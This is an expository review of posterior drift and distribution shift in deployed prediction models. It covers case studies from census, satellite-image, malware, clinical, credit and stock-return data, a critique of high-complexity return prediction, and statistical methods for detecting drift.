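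These results mostly concern differences between places. In the one pair in the table that compares two years, the shift is mostly in the inputs, and Liu and colleagues found input changes prominent only in their comparisons over time. So WhyShift is good evidence that a model moved to another state is likely to encounter posterior drift, but it doesn't show that a model kept in the same place will lose accuracy mainly for that reason. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) argue in *TABRED* that benchmarks for tabular models underrepresent change over time compared with industrial practice.

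### Why images are different

Liu and colleagues expect changed inputs to be the main problem in image recognition unless the labelling is very noisy, because an image, unlike a row of census data, usually contains everything people need to label it. WhyShift contains no images, so it does not test this expectation.

Cai and colleagues measured one such case in neural networks that classify land use from satellite images. The networks were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards with a different mix of regions. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to the features that each network had learned, because raw images have too many dimensions to compare easily.

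| Training method | Loss due to changed inputs | Loss due to changed relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.44 points | −0.04 points | 7.40 points |
| Training that aligns old and new features | 1.74 points | 5.29 points | 7.03 points |

For the ordinary network, the part of the accuracy loss due to a changed relation was close to zero, with a standard error of 0.4 points. This supports the claim about images, though only for one task.

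The aligned network lost almost as much accuracy, but mostly because the relation between features and label changed. Its training made the old and new features hard to tell apart, which also made their relation to the label less stable. Zhao and colleagues showed this effect with an artificial example, and here it occurs in real data. Images therefore have little posterior drift only under some representations. Both networks used the same images and labels, but the changed relation lowered the aligned network's accuracy by more than 5 points and caused almost no measurable loss in the other network.

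### Ageing models in four industries

Most research on models that get worse over time does not measure how much of the loss comes from a changed relation. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks on each of 32 datasets, which covered flight delays at 15 airports, closing prices of 11 stocks, delays at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they fitted a model to one year of data and later compared its squared error with its error at the time of training. They observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of dataset and model type.

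This percentage doesn't measure how many models in actual use get worse, because the deployments were simulated and 26 of the 32 datasets concern flights or stocks. It also doesn't isolate posterior drift. If a stock's price rises above its previous range, for example, a random forest will predict too low, because it averages past outcomes and can't predict above the highest of them. The changed inputs would cause this error even if the relation between today's price and tomorrow's stayed the same. Error can also rise because a period is harder to predict.

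Vela and colleagues chose data without abrupt changes, and found that some models still failed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network began to degrade after a year of accurate predictions, while ridge regression stayed accurate. A fixed model has the same expected error as long as the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes stays the same, so a lasting increase must come from some change in the data. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that degradation is a separate phenomenon that drift can trigger but not fully explain. Their comparison does show that models differ in how sensitive they are to a change, and that a change can easily be missed in a plot of the outcome.

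### Malware detectors

Malware detectors show some of the largest losses in accuracy. Researchers usually evaluate them by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware that the detector catches, and has a maximum of 1. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that published scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware were inflated, partly because researchers had mixed old and new apps in training and testing. Their evidence came from 129,000 apps collected over three years.

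Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They tested Drebin, a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin, a neural network with the same inputs. When they split the apps at random, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. The scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36 when they trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following four years.

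Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split makes the task easier because it usually puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets. A real detector faces families that did not exist when its developers trained it. The random split also provided several times as much training data, so not all of the difference is due to change over time.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, provide a newer and larger measurement, with 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. They report F1 alongside AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious app a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For XGBoost, with inputs taken from each app's code and settings, the averages were:

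| Gap between training and test data | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Shorter | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Longer | 0.32 | 0.85 |

The results with a time gap varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.23 for F1. F1 fell by more than half, but judging by AUC, the old detector still ranked most malicious apps above most harmless ones. Some of the drop in F1 may therefore come from a threshold that no longer suits the scores, which is easier to fix than a wrong ranking.

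F1 also depends on how common malware is. In Kan and colleagues' tests over time, the same Drebin detector's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.53 when they increased the share of malware in the test set from 10% to 90%. A fall in F1 can therefore come partly from label shift.

Neither TESSERACT nor McNdroid isolates posterior drift. DISDE in its current form can't break down a fall in F1, because F1 is not an average of losses over individual cases. New malware families change the inputs, and they may change the relation too. For instance, Kamol and colleagues built their list of code and settings features from 2013 data only, so a detector's inputs leave out any feature that first appeared later. If a new malicious app and a new harmless one differ only in such features, their inputs are identical. A paper that reports "concept drift" may not mean a changed relation either. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark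 of over a million Android apps, defines the term as gradual shifts in the feature distribution, P(X).

### Clinical prediction models

Reports of clinical models losing accuracy are common. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) cites research on worsening predictions of hospital deaths and cardiovascular risk. The cause is often something other than posterior drift. In April 2020, a sepsis alarm at the University of Michigan Hospital began to give false alerts, and the hospital switched it off. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) attributes the false alerts to a change in the patients during the COVID-19 pandemic.

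Ji and colleagues used a better comparison in their own study. They fitted one model to the previous year's data and another to the current year's, then tested both on current patients. If the new model is clearly better, the old one is out of date. A year in which outcomes are harder to predict doesn't distort this comparison, because it affects both models. They applied the test to 242 outcomes between 2015 and 2020, including diagnoses, laboratory results and medical procedures, in insurance records of more than 1.6 million people. They treated each combination of an outcome and a year as one task, giving 1,010 tasks.

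The old model was out of date in 98 tasks, or 9.7%. So after one year, most of the old models were still about as good as new ones for the patient population as a whole. Of the 98 tasks, 62 were in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted medical care. Most of the others concerned laboratory results, and some came from new ways of recording the same test.

Ji and colleagues also tried the more usual method of comparing the old model's accuracy in consecutive years. It flagged 72 tasks, of which 35 did not meet their definition of a shift, and it missed 61 that did. In 2020, for example, the old model for predicting colonoscopies had a higher AUC than in the year before, yet a new model did much better. They classify this case as label shift because colonoscopies became less frequent. But pure label shift leaves the correct ranking of patients unchanged, and AUC measures only the ranking, so something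 else probably changed.

They report a far higher figure for subgroups, with the old model out of date for at least some patients in 93.0% of tasks. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they found the subgroups by looking for combinations of inputs and outcomes for which the new model had the lower loss. Even if two models are equally good and differ only by chance, each will do better on some such combinations, and the pattern can persist in fresh data because both models are fixed.

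The comparison of old and new models comes closer to isolating posterior drift, but it doesn't fully do so. A simple model can become outdated when patients change, because the best simple approximation depends on which patients are common. For a few outcomes, Ji and colleagues therefore looked directly at how the relation had changed:

- **Inpatient consultations.** In 2019, the share of patients who received one within three months fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. Among patients with congestive heart failure, it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, had stopped paying for these consultations, and heart failure is more common among the people it covers.
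- **Nursing care.** In 2016, the share of patients who received it rose from 0.35% to 0.89%. Among those who had left a nursing facility in the previous 30 days, it rose from 16% to 55%.

In both cases, the probability of the outcome changed much more for patients with a particular characteristic than for patients in general. These are clear examples of posterior drift, and at least the first came from a changed rule. We can't infer from them how many of the 98 outdated models had the same problem.

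In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) first test whether any subgroup has had a large loss of accuracy from changed inputs or from a changed relation, and then look for the variables that explain the loss. Their method is one of several formal tests that treat these two kinds of change separately.

### Credit and fraud

Two papers from 2026 show that it is still hard to draw conclusions about posterior drift from accuracy alone. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) examines credit models that have become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. It checks whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does. It attributes the remaining decline to the model itself and interprets this as concept drift. In principle this separates the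 causes, but the remainder also includes any error from the earlier steps, and the bank example shows that the result can depend on which change the analyst considers first.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (October 2026) found no significant loss of accuracy in a fraud detector, although the transactions had changed. In the first two test periods, of 59,054 transactions each, the detector did slightly better than before. The paper takes this as evidence that the relation was stable, but acknowledges that steady performance alone doesn't rule out concept drift.

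The share of fraud also fell from 4.32% in the first period to 3.49% in the second. If this was pure label shift, the odds of fraud for any given transaction fell by about a fifth, so its probability of fraud changed even though the detector's accuracy did not. Comparing the old detector with a new one fitted to each period, as Ji and colleagues did, would have better tested whether the old one was out of date.

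## Does posterior drift explain the uneven record of large models in stock-return prediction?

Stock returns are a harder case than credit or fraud. Even good models explain only a few percent of their variance, so luck can look like a change in the relation between inputs and returns. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) claim in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that market timing improves as an analyst adds parameters far beyond the number of observations. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, and Brown (2025) reports in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* that at least six papers had challenged it by August 2025. Coqueret and Laguerre think that posterior drift explains why the timing strategy does well in some periods and badly in others. Other critics think that the strategy never learned a relation between inputs and returns.

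### Twelve months of data and 12,000 features

Nobody knows the true function that links economic conditions to expected returns. A model with more parameters can approximate it more closely, and a ridge penalty limits the variance that the extra parameters add. Kelly and colleagues prove that, with the right penalty, both forecasts and portfolio performance keep improving as the model grows, but their proof assumes that the function doesn't change.

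They tested the idea on monthly US stock market returns from 1926 to 2020. The inputs were 14 standard indicators, such as the dividend yield and the Treasury bill rate, plus the previous month's return. To turn 15 inputs into thousands, they used random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. For each pair of features, the computer draws a list w of 15 random weights and calculates

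sin(γ w·x) and cos(γ w·x),

where x is the list of inputs and γ is a setting called the bandwidth. A linear regression on many such waves can fit a curved function of the original inputs. A higher γ makes the waves shorter, which allows sharper curves. Kelly and colleagues set it to 2.

Each month, they fitted a ridge regression to the most recent 12 months and took a position equal to its forecast for the next month. The largest model had 12,000 features, so c was 1,000. They repeated this with 1,000 draws of the random weights and averaged the results. The table also gives the information ratio, which is the Sharpe ratio of the part of the return that a constant holding of the market can't explain.

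| Model (12-month training window) | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio | R² on new months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 inputs, almost no penalty | −0.11 | −0.16 | below −100% |
| 15 inputs, heavy penalty | 0.46 | 0.33 | −3.8% |
| 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.6% |

With a heavy penalty, the plain linear model did about as well as the one with 12,000 features. The large model's worst month was milder. With training windows of five and ten years, the large model had the higher information ratio, but the linear model had the higher Sharpe ratio. The paper's introduction describes 0.47 as an improvement over holding the market, but the results table gives it as the strategy's own Sharpe ratio. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate a market Sharpe ratio of 0.51 for 1931–2020 in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. So the strategy may be worth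 adding to a market holding, but it was no better than the market as a replacement.

### Six periods of 15 years

Coqueret and Laguerre repeated the exercise with 600 features and 12 months of data for six separate 15-year periods. With the original bandwidth of 2 and a light penalty, the strategy earned an average of 0.52% a month in 1975–1989 and 7.24% in 2005–2019. An analyst looking back from 1974 would probably have chosen a bandwidth of 1 and hoped for about 5% a month, but would have earned less than 1% a month over the next 15 years.

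These returns are so high because the positions are huge. Over the full sample, the strategy earned about 3% a month with a Sharpe ratio of about 0.3, which implies a volatility of more than 100% a year. Such high volatility makes the averages very uncertain. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio over 15 years is about 1/√15, or 0.26, which is equivalent to 2.6 points of monthly return for this strategy. If the strategy were equally good and equally risky in all six periods, the best and worst would differ by about 6.5 points on average. The actual difference, between 7.24% and 0.52%, is 6.7 points, so it is weak evidence that anything changed.

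Coqueret and Laguerre then let the investor choose the bandwidth that had worked best in the previous period and compared the result with a ridge regression on the 15 original inputs. The table gives average monthly returns in percent.

| Period | Linear, light penalty | Features, light penalty | Linear, heavy penalty | Features, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–1944 | 19.22 | 5.08 | 5.00 | 2.82 |
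| 1945–1959 | 4.97 | 23.45 | 15.28 | 18.92 |
| 1960–1974 | −15.40 | −6.78 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| 1975–1989 | −49.32 | 0.84 | −0.35 | 0.49 |
| 1990–2004 | 3.63 | 4.37 | 7.86 | 3.60 |
| 2005–2019 | 21.01 | 12.11 | 10.38 | 6.33 |
| Full sample | −5.87 | 6.51 | 6.40 | 5.75 |

With a heavy penalty, the linear model earned more in four of the six periods and over the full sample. Its returns were erratic under a light penalty, but this can be explained without drift, because 15 coefficients and 12 observations give a c of 1.25, close to the double-descent peak.

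Average returns are also a poor way to compare strategies whose positions differ in size. A bandwidth near 2 had the best Sharpe ratio in every period but one, so the original choice looks less arbitrary than it does when judged by average returns.

### Did the coefficients change?

For direct evidence of drift, Coqueret and Laguerre regressed returns on ten of the indicators and six lagged returns. They re-estimated the coefficients every month on the previous 15 years of data, then searched them for abrupt changes. Their algorithm, changeforest, trains a random forest to distinguish the coefficients before a given date from those after it, and places a break where the forest does this best. It then repeats the search on either side of the break. It first found a break in December 1982, then two more in November 1963 and January 2002, followed by others.

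This procedure would probably find breaks even if the true coefficients had never changed. Two consecutive estimates share 179 of their 180 months, so sampling error makes the series wander slowly instead of jumping around a fixed level. Estimates 15 years apart share no data and can differ a good deal by chance, so a classifier can easily tell one stretch of the series from another. Coqueret and Laguerre report that the algorithm finds many breaks when they allow shorter segments, as expected from a wandering series.

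Even if the breaks are real, they can't explain much of the strategy's record. The strategy retrains every month on the last 12 months, so a sudden break affects its training data for only a year. Six breaks would affect six years out of 90. For drift to ruin the strategy's performance over a whole 15-year period, the relation would have to keep changing within a year or so, and coefficients estimated over 15 years can't show whether it did.

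In theory, drift would hurt prediction if it occurred. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, proves that drift raises the signal-to-noise ratio that ridge regression on random features needs to beat the zero forecast. If the signal weakens after training, the resulting distortion of the model's relative error grows with the number of features. But neither result shows that drift caused the poor periods in the historical data.

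### The counterfactual without drift

Coqueret and Laguerre also tried to estimate what the strategy would have earned without drift. They multiplied each month's fitted coefficients by that month's features and treated the result as the next month's return. Then they rescaled these artificial returns to match the mean and standard deviation of real returns. The strategy earned far more on the artificial returns, and they attribute the difference to drift.

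However, the artificial returns contain no noise, because the features and fitted coefficients account for all their variance. Almost any method would do better on such data. The series also contains drift, because the fitted coefficients change every month. A fairer comparison would start with fixed coefficients and a realistic amount of noise, then introduce drift while leaving everything else the same.

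### Nagel's explanation: momentum

Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the strategy gets almost no predictive information from its 12 months of data. When a ridgeless regression has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window. The weights depend only on how similar the current inputs are to those of each past month.

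For random Fourier features, this similarity has a simple form. Because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), each pair of features contributes cos(γ w·(x − x′)) to the match between two months with inputs x and x′. Averaged over the random weights, this is

k(x, x′) = exp(−½γ²‖x − x′‖²).

With γ = 2, the similarity is 0.61 for inputs half a unit apart, 0.14 for inputs one unit apart, and almost zero at two units. Thousands of features therefore do roughly what this one formula does with the original 15 inputs. (Kelly and colleagues also rescale the features within each window. Nagel has no formula for this step, but a small adjustment to the one above gives forecasts that have a correlation of 0.93 with theirs.)

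With decades of data, the method would sensibly average the returns that followed past months similar to the present. In a 12-month window, however, the most similar month is usually the latest one, because dividend yields and interest rates change slowly. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to the latest returns, which makes it a momentum strategy, a bet that recent gains or losses will continue. When the inputs are volatile, even recent months look different from the present, so all the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions.

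This explains two other findings. Kelly and colleagues report that the strategy reduced its position before 14 of 15 recessions, and say that it learned to do so. On Nagel's account, the position shrank because the inputs had become more volatile. Coqueret and Laguerre found that returns shrink towards zero at high bandwidths. A high γ makes all months look dissimilar, so the forecasts go to zero.

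Nagel also constructed a simple momentum rule without regression. It weights the last 12 returns from 12 down to 1 and divides the result by the recent variance of the inputs. The table compares the rule's information ratio with that of the 12,000-feature model.

| Data | 12,000 features | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real returns and inputs | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns altered so that they reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
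| Inputs with randomly flipped changes | 0.23 | 0.39 |

In the second row, Nagel added a random series to the real returns. This series tends to partly reverse itself over the following two months, so a method that could learn from 12 months of data should have stopped betting on momentum. The model kept betting on it and lost money, though the loss was only marginally significant (t = −1.8).

For the third row, Nagel kept the size of each unexpected change in the inputs but flipped its sign at random. This removes most of the information the inputs could contain about returns but preserves their slow movement and volatility. The model did almost as well as before, which is hard to explain if it had been using economic information. Nagel acknowledges that the inputs' volatility could still carry some information about returns.

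On the real data, the 12,000-feature model's average return beyond market exposure falls by about two thirds once Nagel controls for the momentum rule, and the rest is not statistically significant.

Nagel also calculates how well the strategy could do if returns depended on 12,000 features and the model included all of them. Twelve observations provide information about only 12 of the 12,000 directions, so the annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.02 with the amount of noise that Kelly and colleagues assume in their theory, and about 0.10 with no noise. Kelly and colleagues report a ratio of more than 0.4.

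If Nagel is right, the drift-free counterfactual has another problem. Its artificial returns are rescaled versions of the model's own forecasts, which are roughly averages of the last 12 returns. Consecutive averages share 11 of their 12 months, so their correlation is about 0.9 even if real returns are pure noise. The artificial series therefore has very strong momentum, which is what the strategy bets on.

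### A change in momentum is also drift

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different tests. When they added an intercept to the regression and centred the features, the forecasts closely followed the simple average of the last 12 returns. In another test, they replaced the features in each training window with a block of features from a randomly chosen period. About two thirds of the 100 models built this way had a higher Sharpe ratio than the model with the correct features.

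They also found that the plain 12-month average timed the market well from 1931 to 1974 but not from 1975 to 2020. The t-statistic for its return beyond market exposure fell from 3.0 in the first period to 0.9 in the second. Nagel likewise finds that almost all the gains came before the 1970s. Coqueret and Laguerre report 7.24% a month for 2005–2019, but that figure includes the effect of market exposure. The strategy mostly holds positive positions, so it earns money in a rising market even if its timing is worthless.

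If momentum did fade in the 1970s, the relation between past returns and the next return changed, which is posterior drift. Coqueret and Laguerre describe a different drift, in which a model learns how economic indicators predict returns and the indicators then no longer predict them as they did. A strategy that always bets on momentum does well while momentum lasts and badly when it stops, without having learned anything from the indicators. The fading is also uncertain. The average's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.52 to 0.35, and a difference of that size between two samples of about 45 years could be chance.

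### Other objections, and the reply

Some critics object to how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. Jonathan Berk points out that they averaged Sharpe ratios over 1,000 random draws, so no investor could have achieved the published figure. Daniel Buncic averaged the forecasts before measuring performance and found that it no longer improved with complexity. According to Nagel, Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is itself a complex model.

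Others question the inputs and the features. Álvaro Cartea and co-authors argue that each added predictor can bring in measurement error. Hasan Fallahgoul shows that rescaling the features within each window breaks an assumption behind the theory of random Fourier features. Nagel adds that dividing returns by their recent volatility, as Kelly and colleagues do, creates some predictability by itself, because a constant expected return divided by volatility is higher when volatility is low. Removing this step lowers the strategy's information ratio only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.26.

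The method has also done less well on exchange rates, where Kılıç (2025), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, found only modest gains in particular settings.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. According to the abstract, the paper explains in detail how complex models learn in small samples, how nominal and effective complexity differ, and what the limits to learning are. The abstract doesn't mention a changing relation between inputs and targets. Kelly and Malamud also ran a placebo test using artificial inputs with constant volatility. Nagel objects that constant volatility removes the volatility timing on which the momentum strategy partly depends, so the model was bound to do worse on these inputs whether or not it had learned anything. Nagel's own test is better because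 it keeps the changes in volatility.

Nagel agrees that large models will often do better than small ones that omit relevant inputs, but objects to the claim that large models can find the relations between inputs and returns in 12 months of data.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

In a discussion also titled *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Lazarus (2022) pointed out that poor forecasts can mean that returns are unpredictable, or that they are predictable through a relation that has many dimensions or changes over time. A low return in 1975–1989 is consistent with each of these explanations.

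A useful test would be to run Nagel's momentum rule over Coqueret and Laguerre's six periods. If the rule and the large model's strategy do well and badly in the same periods, as Nagel's chart of cumulative gains suggests, the model's uneven record can be explained without a change in how the indicators predict returns. Repeating the test with scrambled inputs would show whether the indicators matter in any of the periods.

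Another test is to train a model on some years of a bad period and evaluate it on the other years. If it predicts well while a model from the previous period doesn't, the relation has changed. If both fail, there was probably nothing to learn. Ji and colleagues compared old and new models this way using health insurance records of more than a million patients, but a 15-year period has only 180 monthly returns. If the inputs explain 1% of the variance, the correlation between forecasts and returns is at most 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.075, so even a perfect model would often fail to show a significant result. Data on thousands of individual stocks would give the test more power, though less than the same number of independent returns would, because stock returns move together.

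## How can posterior drift be detected, with and without the true outcomes?

Fifteen years of monthly returns provide too little data for a reliable test, but a spam filter or a credit model may make thousands of predictions a week. If the outcomes arrive soon afterwards, the simplest way to look for drift is to monitor the model's error rate. Most detectors do this, and they differ mainly in their rule for when a rise is too large to be chance.

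### Three error monitors

João Gama and three co-authors published the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. It marks each prediction as right or wrong and then takes three steps:

1. After each case, calculate the error rate r over all n cases so far and its standard error, s = √(r(1 − r)/n).
2. Remember the values r_min and s_min from the moment when r + s was lowest.
3. Give a warning when r + s reaches r_min + 2s_min, and raise an alarm when it reaches r_min + 3s_min.

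Suppose the best error rate so far is 10%, over 1,000 cases. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.0095, so the warning level for r + s is about 0.119 and the alarm level about 0.128.

Because r is an average over all cases since the start, a long stable past makes DDM slow to react. ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing"), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, keeps a window of recent errors instead. It tries many ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the two error rates differ by more than

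√(½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/α)), where n = n₀ + n₁,

it reports a change and drops the older part. The user sets α, which limits the chance of a false alarm at each step.

The Page–Hinkley test goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on industrial inspection. For each case, the test takes the error (1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right), subtracts the average error so far and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running sum. The sum tends to fall while the error rate is stable and climbs after the rate rises. The test raises an alarm once the sum exceeds its lowest point by more than a set threshold.

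The table shows how many new cases each method needs to detect drift if errors arrive exactly at their average rate. ADWIN uses α = 0.002, and Page–Hinkley uses an allowance of 0.005 and a threshold of 50.

| Stable cases before the change | Rise in error rate | DDM | ADWIN | Page–Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% to 30% | 100 | 225 | 290 |
| 10,000 | 10% to 30% | 310 | 215 | 260 |
| 1,000 | 10% to 15% | 700 | never | 2,500 |
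| 10,000 | 10% to 15% | 1,400 | 5,300 | 1,200 |

With ten times as much history, DDM takes two or three times as long to detect a rise. ADWIN needs a long history to detect a small rise, because its formula requires both parts of the window to be large. The three methods have different false-alarm rates at these settings, so the table doesn't show which is best.

### False alarms and delay

Making any of these detectors react faster also causes more false alarms. Halving the Page–Hinkley threshold to 25 cuts the 290 cases in the first row to about 140, but makes a chance run of errors much more likely to set off the alarm.

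The same settings can also give very different results with different models. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran detectors on an artificial data stream with gradual drift and changed only the classifier whose errors the detectors monitored. They used naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive.

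| Classifier and detector | Average cases between false alarms | Average delay in cases | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes, DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree, ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree, DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |

With naive Bayes, DDM almost never raised a false alarm but missed most of the drifts. With the tree, it raised false alarms about 170 times as often. A detector's published false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with another model.

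### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test set to a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the analyst runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. If nothing changes, an analyst who tests each week's new cases has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that recomputing an ordinary confidence bound after every case also produces too many false alarms, and that dividing the permitted error rate among all the checks makes the test much less sensitive.

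Their solution is a confidence bound that holds at all times at once. From labelled cases (cases with known outcomes) that were not in the training data, they calculate an upper bound U on the model's old risk. As new outcomes arrive, they keep updating a lower bound L on its new risk, and they raise an alarm when

L > U + tolerance.

The tolerance is the largest rise in risk that the user is willing to ignore. If the true rise never exceeds it, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen level, however long the monitoring lasts. The method works for any loss with a fixed upper limit, and it accepts outcomes that arrive late or in batches. In the paper's simulations, U was about 2.5 points above the estimated old error with 1,000 held-out cases, so with a tolerance of 5 points, L had to be about 7.5 points above that estimate to trigger an alarm.

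If the new distribution keeps changing, the guarantee applies to the average risk since monitoring began, which can hide a late change. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 10,000 cases and then doubles. The average passes 15% only after another 10,000 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a standard remedy of starting a new test at every case and stopping when any test raises an alarm. This gives a weaker guarantee. With a level of 0.001 for each test, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 cases.

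### Betting against stability

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the conformal test martingale, which tests for any change in the data instead of a rise in risk. It scores each case by how badly the model predicted it, for example by the absolute error. The p-value of a new case is the share of scores so far that are larger than its own, with ties broken at random. If the distribution stays the same, these p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

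An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the next p-value will be small, meaning that the model's error will be unusually large. One such bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, which is a factor of 1.45 for p = 0.05 and 0.55 for p = 0.95. The bet is fair if nothing has changed, because the factor then averages 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth from fair bets ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding when nothing has changed.

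If drift makes the errors so large that every p-value falls below one half, the wealth typically grows by 24% per case and reaches 100 after about 21 cases. Before the drift, a gambler who always makes this bet typically loses over 4% per case. Practical versions therefore split the wealth among several bets and leave some of it unbet.

In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, conformal martingales reacted in much the same way to slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift. They also missed most sudden harmful changes that came after only 100 cases. One reason is that the new cases join the comparison sample, so large errors soon stop looking unusual. Two recent papers instead compare every new case with a fixed set of old ones. The p-values are then no longer independent, because they share the same old cases. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) builds on a method that adds a penalty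 for the uncertainty in the old sample. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) calculates the exact probability of each possible next rank given the earlier ones, so that the bets stay fair.

An ordinary martingale can also raise an alarm over a harmless covariate shift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by weighting the past scores. If older patients have become twice as common, for example, the scores of past older patients count twice as much. An alarm then means that P(Y|X) has changed or that the weights are wrong. In a test of both methods on medical spending data with a harmless covariate shift, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm.

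They also compared detection delays under posterior drift with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods. The first two columns of results allow a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the last two allow one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average.

| Data | WATCH (1% ever) | Risk monitoring (1% ever) | WATCH (1 per 20,000) | Risk monitoring (1 per 20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
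| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the strict criterion, but it had little or no advantage on two of the three datasets under the looser one. Some of its advantage may come from its martingale scores, which also reflect how large an error was, whereas the risk monitor recorded only whether an outcome fell outside a predicted range.

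### Was it the relation that changed?

Errors can rise because of covariate shift or noisier outcomes. Posterior drift can also leave the error rate unchanged, as it did for the bank whose two types of applicant moved in opposite directions. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) cites a proof by Fabian Hinder and colleagues that no detector based on a model's loss alone can catch every real drift.

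WATCH narrows down the cause of an alarm by running a second martingale on the inputs alone. Prinster and colleagues diagnose a change in P(Y|X) if only the main martingale raises an alarm, and a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct if both do. This rule gives the wrong diagnosis in the common case where the inputs and the relation change together, because both martingales then raise an alarm and the diagnosis is covariate shift.

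Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, test P(Y|X) directly. Their method, DetectShift, measures change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over new cases of the logarithm of

(probability under the new distribution) / (probability under the old one).

The logarithm turns the product P(Y|X)P(X) into a sum, so the divergence splits exactly:

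KL(X, Y) = KL(Y|X) + KL(X).

For example, if the input distribution is unchanged and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 for every input, KL(X) is zero and KL(Y|X) is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75.

DetectShift estimates these quantities by training two classifiers to distinguish old cases from new ones, one using only the inputs and the other using both inputs and outcomes. With equal numbers of old and new cases, a classifier's odds of "new" against "old" estimate the ratio in the definition. The average logarithm of these odds over new cases estimates KL(X) for the first classifier and KL(X, Y) for the second. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives the estimate of KL(Y|X).

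Even without drift, the estimate is rarely exactly zero. DetectShift therefore fits a model of Y given X to old and new cases together, replaces each new outcome in the test set with a random draw from that model, and recalculates the estimate. It repeats this many times (100 in the main experiments). If the real estimate is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the relation has probably changed.

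The false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term for the error in the fitted model of Y given X, and this term can be large. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.50 for each of 1,000 test cases and the fitted model gives 0.52, the guaranteed limit rises from 5% to about 52%. The actual rate may be much lower. A larger test set raises the limit further unless the fitted model also improves.

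Maia Polo and colleagues also tested DetectShift on two image datasets and one set of product reviews, in which they had altered the mix of classes without changing the examples within each class. It correctly detected a change in P(Y|X) and none in P(X|Y), while the existing tests they tried missed the change in P(Y|X). They then applied DetectShift to credit records of a million Brazilians. From February 2020, as the pandemic began to affect repayments, changes in the outcomes and in their relation to the inputs made up a larger part of the total shift.

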